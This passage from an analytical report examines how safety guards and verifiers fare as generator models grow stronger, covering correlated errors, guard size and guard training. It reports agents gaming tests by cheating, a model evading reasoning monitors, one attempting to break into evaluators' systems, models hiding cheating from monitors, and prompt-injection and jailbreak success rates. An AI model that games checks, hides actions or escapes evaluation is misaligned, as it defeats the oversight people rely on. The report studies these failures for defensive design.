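Verifiers also accepted more of the correct solutions from strong generators, so they were more lenient towards these models overall. A lower threshold for flagging errors might recover some of the lost recall, but we can't tell from this experiment how much, because the verifiers gave yes/no verdicts without a score. An operator whose guard gives a score can use safe answers from the new generator, which are easy to collect, to reset its threshold.

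### Errors on the surface and errors underneath

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in recall to the kinds of mistakes each generator makes. They had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its wrong solutions contained these surface-level errors.

In one problem, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The 8-billion-parameter Llama correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 100%. A verifier can reject this solution because it contradicts itself. A strong generator is more likely to omit a case at the start and reason consistently from there, so the verifier has to identify the missing case.

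A verifier that is better at solving problems is generally better at judging solutions, but how much better depends on the difficulty of the problem. Zhou and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of correct solutions accepted. On problems of medium difficulty, which the 15 models solved in 40% to 50% of attempts, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's ability to solve problems, with a correlation above 0.9.

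On hard mathematics problems, verification accuracy levelled off as solving ability rose. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved about 60% of one hard group and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 as verifiers. On the easiest problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 both solved nearly everything, but their accuracies as verifiers differed by about 0.1. Being able to solve a problem is evidently not enough to detect a subtle mistake in a solution to it.

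Hard problems also cause false alarms, because verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its explanation contained a mistake in solving the problem 39.1% of the time.

A more capable verifier helped little with strong generators. GPT-4o's advantage over the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 shrank as the generator improved, because both caught fewer errors. On the reasoning problems, both caught less than half of the strongest generator's errors, and Qwen2.5 caught slightly more than GPT-4o.

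Weak generators gained much more from a verifier than strong ones did. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was 10.3 points less accurate than the 27-billion-parameter version. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap fell to 2.5 points. On the same problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 filtered by GPT-4o reached 95.4% accuracy, about the same as GPT-4o alone (95.2%). GPT-4o used 193 tokens per problem as a verifier and 482 as a generator.

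### How shared errors lower recall

A guard also has low recall if it tends to fail on the same cases as the generator. Suppose a product receives 1,000 harmful requests, and the generator gives a harmful answer to 100 of them and refuses the rest. Suppose also that the guard would miss 200 harmful answers if the generator answered all 1,000 requests harmfully. The table shows two ways these failures could overlap.

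| | Independent: guard catches | Independent: guard misses | Shared: guard catches | Shared: guard misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator answers harmfully | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Generator refuses | 720 | 180 | 750 | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 |

On a benchmark with a harmful answer to every request, the guard would have 80% recall whether the two models' failures are independent or overlap as shown. In the product, the guard can only catch harmful answers that the generator writes, so recall depends only on the first row. It is 80% if the failures are independent and 50% if they overlap. With the overlap, the number of harmful answers that reach users rises from 20 to 50, although neither model is worse on its own.

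Let f be the share of harmful requests on which the generator fails, q the share on which the guard would miss a harmful answer, and φ the correlation between the two kinds of failure. Then:

recall = 1 - q - φ × √(q(1 - q)(1 - f) / f)

In the shared case, φ is 0.25. Under the formula, a given correlation also lowers recall more when the generator fails less often. With q at 20% and φ at 0.1, recall is 68% if the generator fails on 10% of harmful requests and 40% if it fails on 1%. Switching to a safer generator can therefore lower a guard's recall even if the generator's harmful answers are no more fluent and no better hidden. In practice, changing the generator may also change φ.

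Karne's test suggests that such overlap occurs with harmful requests, because the indirect wording that lowered every guard's recall also led the generator to answer more of them.

### How similar models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

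Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. Choosing a guard from another company therefore helps less than it might seem, especially if both models are strong. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

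One study used some models' answers as the key for marking others. If the judge and the judged model make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as right. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, and often overrated models from their own provider the most.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judge models marked other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy, since more accurate models would agree more with a good judge anyway. For instance, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 marked 71% of the answers from its 7-billion-parameter relative as correct, compared with 67% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, even though the Llama model was right more often on the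 multiple-choice version with known answers, at 51% to 41%.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on solver-verifier pairs, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. The more a solver's solutions resembled those the verifier would write, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, which lowered its recall. Similarity and strength are hard to separate here because capable models tend to resemble one another.

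Lu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improves from keeping only the solutions that a verifier accepts. For recent reasoning models, the improvement was largest with a verifier from a different family and close to zero when a model checked its own work. These models often check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3's own checks have therefore already failed to catch many of the errors left in its solutions.

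Many guards come from the same model families as popular generators, as Qwen3Guard does with Qwen3 and Llama Guard with Llama. A guard paired with a generator from its own family may have lower recall than the benchmark suggests, but Kim, Goel, Lu and their colleagues tested general-purpose models rather than guards, on questions with right answers. Safety training gives a guard knowledge that its base model lacked, which could reduce the overlap between its errors and the generator's.

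Adding more judges is a limited remedy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation, is:

independent judges = n / (1 + (n - 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Even a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and decision models, another type of automated judge, mark work against written criteria. Their errors were correlated, and combining them in a cascade brought only small gains.

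### Does the pattern hold for harmful content?

Harmful text is often easy to recognise, whereas a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can look just like a right one. A guard can recognise bomb-making instructions by their subject, whichever model wrote them, without working out whether they would succeed. A stronger generator might even write clearer instructions that are easier to flag.

Zhou and colleagues ranked generators from weak to strong by how many problems they solved, but how often a generator produces harmful text, and what kind, depends heavily on its safety training. A very capable model without that training may answer harmful requests openly, and those answers are easy for a guard to detect.

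The closest safety test is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The researchers used five methods to attack four generators with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. They then ran four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of generator and attack.

Answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. On undisguised harmful requests, one judge was right on 45% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Small models may write more muddled or half-compliant answers, which are hard to classify.

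This result is weak evidence about recall in a product. To save money, the researchers labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most obvious refusals and any harmful answers that judge had missed. The remaining harmless answers were unusually hard to classify, which helps explain why the judges did little better than chance. Accuracy also combines misses with false alarms, so a judge could have higher recall on one generator's answers and still be less accurate on them.

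The judges tended to get the same answers wrong. Three judges that were right on 51% to 59% of answers overall were right on only 17% to 30% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong. Some of this overlap could arise because the judges all favour the same verdict. If they all flag nearly everything, they will all be wrong on the harmless answers.

Few other guard tests separate their results by generator, and the samples can be very small. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) has 540 answers from ten generators, with 33 to 69 from each. Even if all the answers were unsafe, a recall of 80% for one generator would have a margin of error of 9 to 14 percentage points. *TRACE* has answers from two safety-trained models and from versions of both with the tendency to refuse removed, but its main results combine all four models.

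A generator's style can change a guard's recall even when the harm stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in the style of a story. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers the same labels as the originals. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each guard missed.

| Guard | Original answers | Rewritten as stories |
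|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

Turning the answers into bullet points hardly changed any guard's miss rate. The test had only 50 harmful answers, but the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of them after the rewriting. A new generator that writes in a different style could therefore lower recall, whether or not it is more capable.

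### Harm that is hard to see

Some harmful answers do resemble wrong solutions in mathematics, because the guard can detect the harm only by checking the content. Medical advice may be fluent and well organised but give the wrong dose, and a program may work as requested but contain a deliberate weakness. The fall in recall that Zhou and colleagues measured is more likely to carry over to these cases.

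Medical advice may be harder to check than code. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles and least with questions of fact, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. A guard that doesn't know the right dose can't recognise a wrong one, even if its policy clearly forbids dangerous advice. Automated tests can run code, though a hidden weakness may appear only under conditions that the tests leave out.

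Breaking a judgement into narrow questions can make hidden problems easier to find. In *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025), language models judged an AI agent that broke into a practice computer network, making an average of 138 tool calls per attempt. Each judge could search the record for evidence and answered yes/no questions, such as whether the agent had stayed away from a forbidden machine. The best judge reached an F1 of 0.83 against human experts, and some models weaker and cheaper than the agent's could also judge the attempts adequately. However, all the attempts came from GPT-4.1, so the results don't establish whether a stronger agent's violations would be harder to find.

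The generators in these experiments did not try to hide their mistakes. A model that conceals what it is doing would be harder to check. GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026).

An operator changing generators can measure the effect on the guard's recall by giving the old and new models the same risky prompts, labeling their answers, and comparing recall on each model's unsafe ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, the operator needs about 290 unsafe answers from each generator. If the new model answers only 1% of the risky prompts unsafely, the operator has to generate about 29,000 answers with it.

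## Whether a capable generator needs only a modest judge

Cost is one reason to pair a large generator with a much smaller guard, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama generator that Wang and colleagues list beside the original Llama Guard. But there is also an argument that the pairing makes sense in principle:

1. Checking an answer is easier than producing one, so the checker can be less capable than the generator.
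2. A better generator produces fewer unsafe outputs, so the guard has less to catch.
3. Extra compute therefore prevents more harm in the generator than in the guard.

### Is checking easier than producing?

A modest judge is usually enough for plainly harmful text, and even very small guards do well on it. But a modest judge may miss errors that look like good answers. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers caught far fewer of a strong generator's mistakes in mathematics than of a weak one's.

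A weaker model may still be a useful monitor. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which weaker models detected cheating by reading a stronger model's written reasoning. But the experiment also showed that training a model too hard against its monitor can teach the model to hide what it is doing.

### Varying the size of each stage

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested how model size matters for producing and for checking. In their pipeline, a generator writes a first solution, a critic comments on it, and a refiner uses the comments to write the final version. They varied the size of one stage at a time and kept the other two at the largest size. They used six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, then repeated the experiment with four Gemma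 3 models, from 1 billion to 27 billion.

The five tasks were planning a day of meetings, summarising news articles, solving logic puzzles, making programs faster, and writing a missing sentence in a story. The table gives the gap between the best and worst scores as one stage changes size, in percentage points except for the stories, which GPT-4 rated on a separate scale.

| Task | Qwen3: generator | Qwen3: critic | Qwen3: refiner | Gemma 3: generator | Gemma 3: critic | Gemma 3: refiner |
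|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Summaries | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| Programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

Critic size mattered least on every task in both families. Averaged over the generator sizes, even the 0.6-billion-parameter critic improved on having no critic by 9.7 points on meetings, 4.6 on summaries, 8.0 on puzzles, 9.0 on programs and 3.7 on the story scale.

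Critic size still made a difference on some tasks. On summaries, the choice of critic changed the score by up to 8 points, which is more than the smallest critic added. On meetings, the choice of critic mattered about as much as having one. Having a critic clearly mattered more than its size only on puzzles, programs and stories. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different combinations of models.

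To find out why size mattered so little, Yang and colleagues scored samples of the comments by hand. On logic puzzles, 70% of the largest critic's comments and 64% of the smallest critic's contained no misleading advice. The largest critic did better mainly because it found more errors. In one plan, both critics noticed that a meeting was 15 minutes too short, but only the larger one noticed that another meeting fell partly outside the person's free hours.

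A guard using either model would have blocked that plan, since one violation is enough. But a guard using the smaller model would pass an answer whose only violation was the one that model overlooked. Such misses lower recall, so the larger model's advantage probably matters more in a guard than it did in this pipeline.

The strong refiner was also less likely to follow bad comments. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the smallest refiner made a solution worse. In nine of them, it followed misleading comments that the 32-billion-parameter refiner ignored. In the other 41, the comments were not misleading, but the small refiner damaged parts of the solution that were already correct. When a guard blocks an answer, no strong model comes after it that could ignore a mistaken decision.

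The tasks also tested output quality and involved no harmful content or attacker. The experiment is good evidence that a small critic is enough to advise a strong refiner, but much weaker evidence that a small guard is enough to decide alone what users see.

### Changing only the judge

Small judges look worse in safety experiments that keep the generator fixed and change the judge. In *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a method called SafeCoDe on models that answer questions about images. The image can make a harmless question dangerous, as when "How do I run faster?" accompanies a picture of a cliff instead of a park.

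SafeCoDe compares the generator's word probabilities for the real image with those for a noisy copy, and favours words that depend on what the image shows. It also uses a judge model to label the situation safe or unsafe, then raises or lowers the probability of refusal words at the start of the answer based on that label. The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL generator.

| Version | Unsafe cases handled correctly, chat | Unsafe cases handled correctly, physical tasks | Overall accuracy | Harmless questions refused |
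|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 12.8% | 11.1% | 53.4% | 23.7% |
| Image comparison, no judge | 37.3% | 12.2% | 56.9% | 6.7% |
| With a 3-billion-parameter judge | 19.6% | 20.1% | 55.9% | 14.8% |
| With a 32-billion-parameter judge | 32.7% | 31.9% | 63.0% | 7.7% |
| With GPT-4o as judge | 37.0% | 35.6% | 65.0% | 6.3% |

The system with the 3-billion-parameter judge does better than the generator alone, and the 32-billion-parameter judge helps much more. However, the smallest judge makes the system slightly less accurate than it is with no judge and more than doubles needless refusals. A likely reason is that a wrong "safe" verdict suppresses a refusal the generator would otherwise have given, which can't happen with a guard that can only block answers.

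Liu and colleagues conclude that SafeCoDe doesn't need a particularly powerful judge. GPT-4o adds only two points of accuracy over the 32-billion-parameter judge, but that judge is the same model as the generator, and so no smaller. Using one model for both roles does support the claim that checking is easier than generating. Asking the model for a verdict first raised accuracy from 56.9% to 63.0%, so it could recognise dangers that it overlooked when simply answering.

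In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search the web and write reports. Their system, DeepResearchGuard, checks the request, the research plan, the sources and the finished report. They tried three guards with the same generator, and also changed the generator while keeping the guard fixed.

| Generator | Guard | Defence success rate | Needless refusals |
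|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 32.4% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | GPT-4o | 53.6% | 3.7% |
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 53.7% | 6.5% |
| o4-mini | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 | None | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | o4-mini | 57.4% | 6.2% |

The system stops more harm with GPT-5 as the guard than with GPT-4o, but it also refuses more harmless requests. GPT-5 is better than o4-mini on both measures, so its lead does not come only from flagging more.

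The table can also be used to test the argument's conclusion. In a system that uses o4-mini as both generator and guard, upgrading the generator to GPT-5 adds 3.6 points of defence success, while upgrading the guard instead adds 8.8. With no guard, the same generator upgrade adds 14.9 points, so the o4-mini guard was already stopping much of the harm that a better generator would have avoided.

Chance could explain part of the gap between the two upgrades. The published percentages are consistent with counts out of about 830 queries, which gives each a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Current models would also have different rates, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025.

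### What a low unsafe rate is worth

The residual harm formula implies that a better generator leaves less for the guard to do, and current figures show how large the effect can be. In early December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat by passing the check on a task without really doing it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates over 25 scenarios ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

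Suppose that a guard catches 60% of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating. The share of runs with uncaught cheating is then 0.8% × 0.40 = 0.32%. For a generator with cheating rate u, the recall needed to match that is:

required recall = 1 - 0.32% / u

| Generator | Cheating rate | Uncaught at 60% recall | Recall needed for 0.32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.32% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.6% | 92.2% |
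| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 20.4% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 25.1% | 99.5% |

A recall of 99.5% is far above what guards achieve on difficult material. Even without a guard, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be lower than the 1.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash with a guard that has 98% recall.

This calculation assumes that the guard has the same recall on every generator's cheating and that all cheating is equally harmful. It also applies the cheating rates from the tests to real work, where agents probably cheat less often because the test scenarios give them an opportunity to cheat. An ordinary content guard wouldn't detect most cheating, so the operator would need a monitor that reads the agent's actions.

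Even the lowest rate in the table may be too high for some uses. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target should be very close to zero, because agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent had 100 opportunities a day and 0.32% ended in uncaught cheating, it would cheat without being caught at least once on about 27% of days.

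The main objection is that a more capable generator isn't necessarily safer. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds no clear trend with capability. The institute thinks that how developers train their models has a large influence on cheating.

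An older test supports the same conclusion. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a benchmark in which an agent can use a safe method that keeps failing or a harmful one that works. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful method in 79% of cases, and the much smaller Qwen3 8B did so in 75.2%.

A single model's unsafe rate can also change a great deal with the situation. OpenAI's o3 chose the harmful method in 2.2% of cases without pressure and 10.5% under maximum pressure. When the harmful tool also had an innocent-sounding name, the rate was 40.3%. A guard with constant recall would let through about 18 times as much harm in that condition as it would without pressure. Newer models have replaced all three models, but a builder who chooses a guard based on a generator's unsafe rate without pressure can still underestimate how much harm the guard will let through.

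Unsafe rates also vary by hazard. Gray Swan's tests include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on that test, at 2.3%, although another Google model had the highest cheating rate in the table above.

A better generator therefore needs only a modest judge if developers have trained it to behave better, but not if it just has more parameters or greater general ability.

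### Where extra spending helps most

Even if both premises are true, the guard could still be the better place to spend on extra compute, because a small guard is cheap to enlarge. The builder should spend wherever the same money brings the larger proportional reduction, whether in the generator's unsafe outputs or in the guard's misses.

In the earlier cost example, replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter guard with the 8-billion-parameter one adds about $42 per million answers, or less than 5% of the cost of running both models. If the larger guard raised recall from 80% to 81%, it would miss 5% fewer unsafe answers. Spending 5% more on the generator would have to reduce unsafe outputs by at least 5% to match that.

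Sometimes a larger guard brings no such gain. Kavumba and colleagues' streaming guards missed about the same share of unsafe answers at every size. The calculation also leaves out that the builder may already be paying for a better generator to give users better answers, in which case any reduction in unsafe outputs comes at no extra cost. That is a good reason to choose a safe generator, but it doesn't show that the guard should stay small.

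### Deliberate misuse

The argument that a capable generator needs only a modest judge relies on the generator's average rate of unsafe responses, but attackers look for the requests on which it fails. In Anthropic's test of its first classifiers, the guards provided most of the protection against jailbreaks, even though the generator was capable and had safety training.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt gets past both models with probability u(1 - r), and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

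chance of success = 1 - (1 - u(1 - r))^k

At a success rate of 0.32% per attempt, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If the guard's recall rises from 60% to 99%, the success rate per attempt falls to 0.008% and the chance of at least one success falls to about 8%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. An attacker learns from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, but a guard that blocks one wording may also block most of its variants.

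Gray Swan's injection test counts a model as compromised if any of up to 15 attacks works. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a 64.7% compromise rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the attacks were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attack would produce that figure. iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

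### Rare but severe harm

A guard can miss the most harmful outputs with little effect on its overall recall. Suppose one unsafe output in 1,000 is severe, such as usable instructions for a weapon, and does 10,000 times as much damage as an ordinary one. The severe outputs then account for about 91% of total damage. A guard that catches 80% of the ordinary unsafe outputs and none of the severe ones would have an overall recall of 79.9%.

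For severe harms, the builder needs to measure recall separately and may have good reason to pay for a large guard even when the generator rarely fails. A cascade can limit the cost by sending only content on those topics to the large guard.

### Errors that become harder to see

A better generator may also lower the guard's recall, and the cheating table shows how this could cancel the benefit. If an operator replaced a generator that cheats in 4.1% of runs with one that cheats in 0.8%, but the guard's recall fell from 92% to 60%, the guard would miss cheating in about 0.3% of runs in both cases.

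AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, even if they don't cheat more often. In one AISI test, where a configuration error had made the task impossible, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but one such attempt is more serious than many wrong answers to a programming exercise.

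A monitor can't rely on the generator's own account either. When the institute asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. A monitor therefore has to examine the actions themselves, which probably takes more ability than reading an admission of cheating.

### Training the generator to suit its guard

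A developer can train the generator to produce answers that a modest guard can classify correctly, instead of using a larger guard. Guards tend to make mistakes on answers that score near their threshold. Training the generator only to avoid being blocked can increase those mistakes, because the generator may learn to write answers that barely pass.

Ball and Haupt train the generator to stay away from the threshold on either side, a method they call boundary guidance. Each training answer earns this reward:

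reward = helpfulness score + |t - 0.5|

Here t is the guard's probability that the answer is unsafe, and 0.5 is the threshold. The second term is close to zero when t is 0.45 or 0.55, and close to its maximum of 0.5 when t is 0.02 or 0.98.

The formula also rewards clearly unsafe answers, because the guard will block them. At a well-chosen threshold, blocking and passing an answer are equally good for the operator. Passing is better at lower scores and blocking at higher ones, so the value of the whole system is lowest at the threshold. The proof assumes that a higher score always means a higher chance of harm.

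The researchers trained four generators of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks. The guard was the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2. GPT-4.1 then rated what the user would see, with a blocked answer counting as harmless but unhelpful. Harmfulness fell for all four generators. Helpfulness rose for two and didn't change significantly for the others.

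They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with weaker guards, using only the second term of the reward.

| Guard | Parameters | Harmfulness, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 0.19, 0.03 | 2.72, 2.75 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 0.46, 0.11 | 2.99, 2.10 |
| Granite Guardian HAP | 125 million | 0.50, 0.14 | 3.02, 2.71 |

After training, the system with the 125-million-parameter guard is about as helpful as the untrained system with Llama Guard 2, and slightly less harmful, so training the generator made up for using a guard 64 times smaller. But training made the generator less helpful with both weaker guards, though not with Llama Guard 2. Ball and Haupt conclude that the method needs a guard of some minimum strength. Size alone doesn't predict which guards are strong enough, since training with ShieldGemma reduced helpfulness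 more than training with the much smaller Granite model.

The generator can also be too weak. With the same guard-only reward, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 learned to refuse nearly everything. Another variant rewarded the generator for making its answers to unsafe prompts more blatantly harmful, so that the guard would catch them more easily. This made the system more harmful for three of the four generators, because the guard still missed some of those answers.

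The method is risky when a guard is confidently wrong. If the guard gives some kind of harmful answer a very low score, that answer earns nearly the full reward, and the generator may learn to produce more of them. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this risk, and they leave open what happens if an operator trains the generator with one guard and later switches to another guard.

### Using the guard as an adviser

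A guard can also advise the generator instead of blocking it. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, trained a guard called GuardAdvisor that labels a prompt and writes a short explanation. If it finds a concern, the software adds the explanation to the start of the prompt before the generator answers. In one example, a blocking guard would have refused a creative request, but the advised generator wrote a romantic scene without explicit content.

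This makes false alarms much less costly, because a capable generator can ignore a mistaken warning, as the large refiner did in Yang and colleagues' pipeline. The disadvantage is that it can ignore a correct one too. If h is the share of correct warnings that the generator follows, then:

effective recall = r × h

GuardAdvisor correctly labels 86% of harmful prompts. If the generator followed 90% of the warnings, effective recall would be 77%. A jailbreak that weakens the generator's safety training could lower the share of warnings it follows when they matter most.

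The tests of answer quality can't determine how large h is, because they covered only harmless prompts. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without advice from a specialised adviser. On prompts with typos and other noise, the advised answer won 63% of comparisons and lost 34%. On prompts that test honesty, such as requests for live data that the model can't access, it won 69% and lost 28%. When GPT-4o gave the advice instead, the advised answer to noisy prompts won 39% and lost 59%, so the specialised adviser was more useful on those prompts than a strong general model.

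GuardAdvisor took less than 5% as long to run as the two generators tested, which had 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Total delay rose by 2% to 3% when one prompt in 1,000 was harmful, and by 8% to 10% when one in ten was, because the generator has to answer harmful prompts a second time. The estimate counts a second answer only for those prompts. Typos and honesty concerns also trigger advice, so the delay could be considerably longer in a product whose users make many typos.
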